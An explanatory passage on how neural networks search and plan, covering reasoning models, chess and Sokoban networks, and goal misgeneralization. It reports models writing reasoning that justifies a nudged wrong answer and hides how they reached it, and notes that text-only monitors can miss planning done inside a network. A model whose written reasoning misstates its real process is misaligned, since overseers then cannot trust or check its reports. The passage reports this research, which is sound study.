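The transformers in this proof do most of their search in the text they write. Each pass only chooses the next node, and anyone can read the earlier choices in the text. The chess network instead does all its looking ahead within one pass, and the Sokoban network keeps its plans in internal numbers that nobody could read until researchers decoded them.

Today's reasoning models also search in text. Developers deliberately train them to do this, often by rewarding correct final answers, so the searching itself is no surprise. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model that learned through reinforcement learning to notice and correct its own mistakes as it reasoned. The results of such a search can still surprise developers, particularly when the reward has a loophole.

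Written candidates are easier to study than internal ones because a researcher can delete or replace one and see whether the answer changes. These tests are necessary because the text doesn't always show how the model reached its answer. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers nudged models toward a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning to justify it. Those models must have been using the suggested answer before they wrote the reasoning.

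A model could do both kinds of search at once, reasoning in text while also planning within each pass. Hanna and Ameisen consider this a safety concern because a monitor that reads only the text would miss the planning. They found little complex planning in Qwen models, but the largest they tested had only 14 billion weights. They also suggest that reinforcement learning could encourage more of it. In pretraining, a badly planned word does little harm to what follows because the model always continues from the correct previous words, but in reinforcement learning it has to continue from its own mistakes.

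### Search for an unintended objective

Most of these systems work toward a goal their developers or users gave them. The chess network looks for winning moves, and its failures with sacrifices come from a tendency to play safe, which conflicts with its training objective. The rhyming models complete a couplet that the user asked for. In the graph experiments, the prompt states the target.

The Sokoban network is the only partial exception. Its training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, so a planner with that objective would take route length into account. The network's internal scores ignore length, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. They call the difference benign, and it is, since the network still selects moves to put the boxes on the targets.

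Some trained agents have acquired unintended goals. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. But the experiment showed only the agent's behavior, and an agent can run to the end of a level without comparing plans. None of the studies described here found an internal search directed at a goal the developers would have rejected.

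It is hard to say how much this absence means, because researchers have studied very few networks closely. The Sokoban network has 1.29 million weights, less than 1/100,000 as many as GPT-3. An explanation of how the Sokoban network plans came six years after the first report that it seemed to do so, and is still incomplete.
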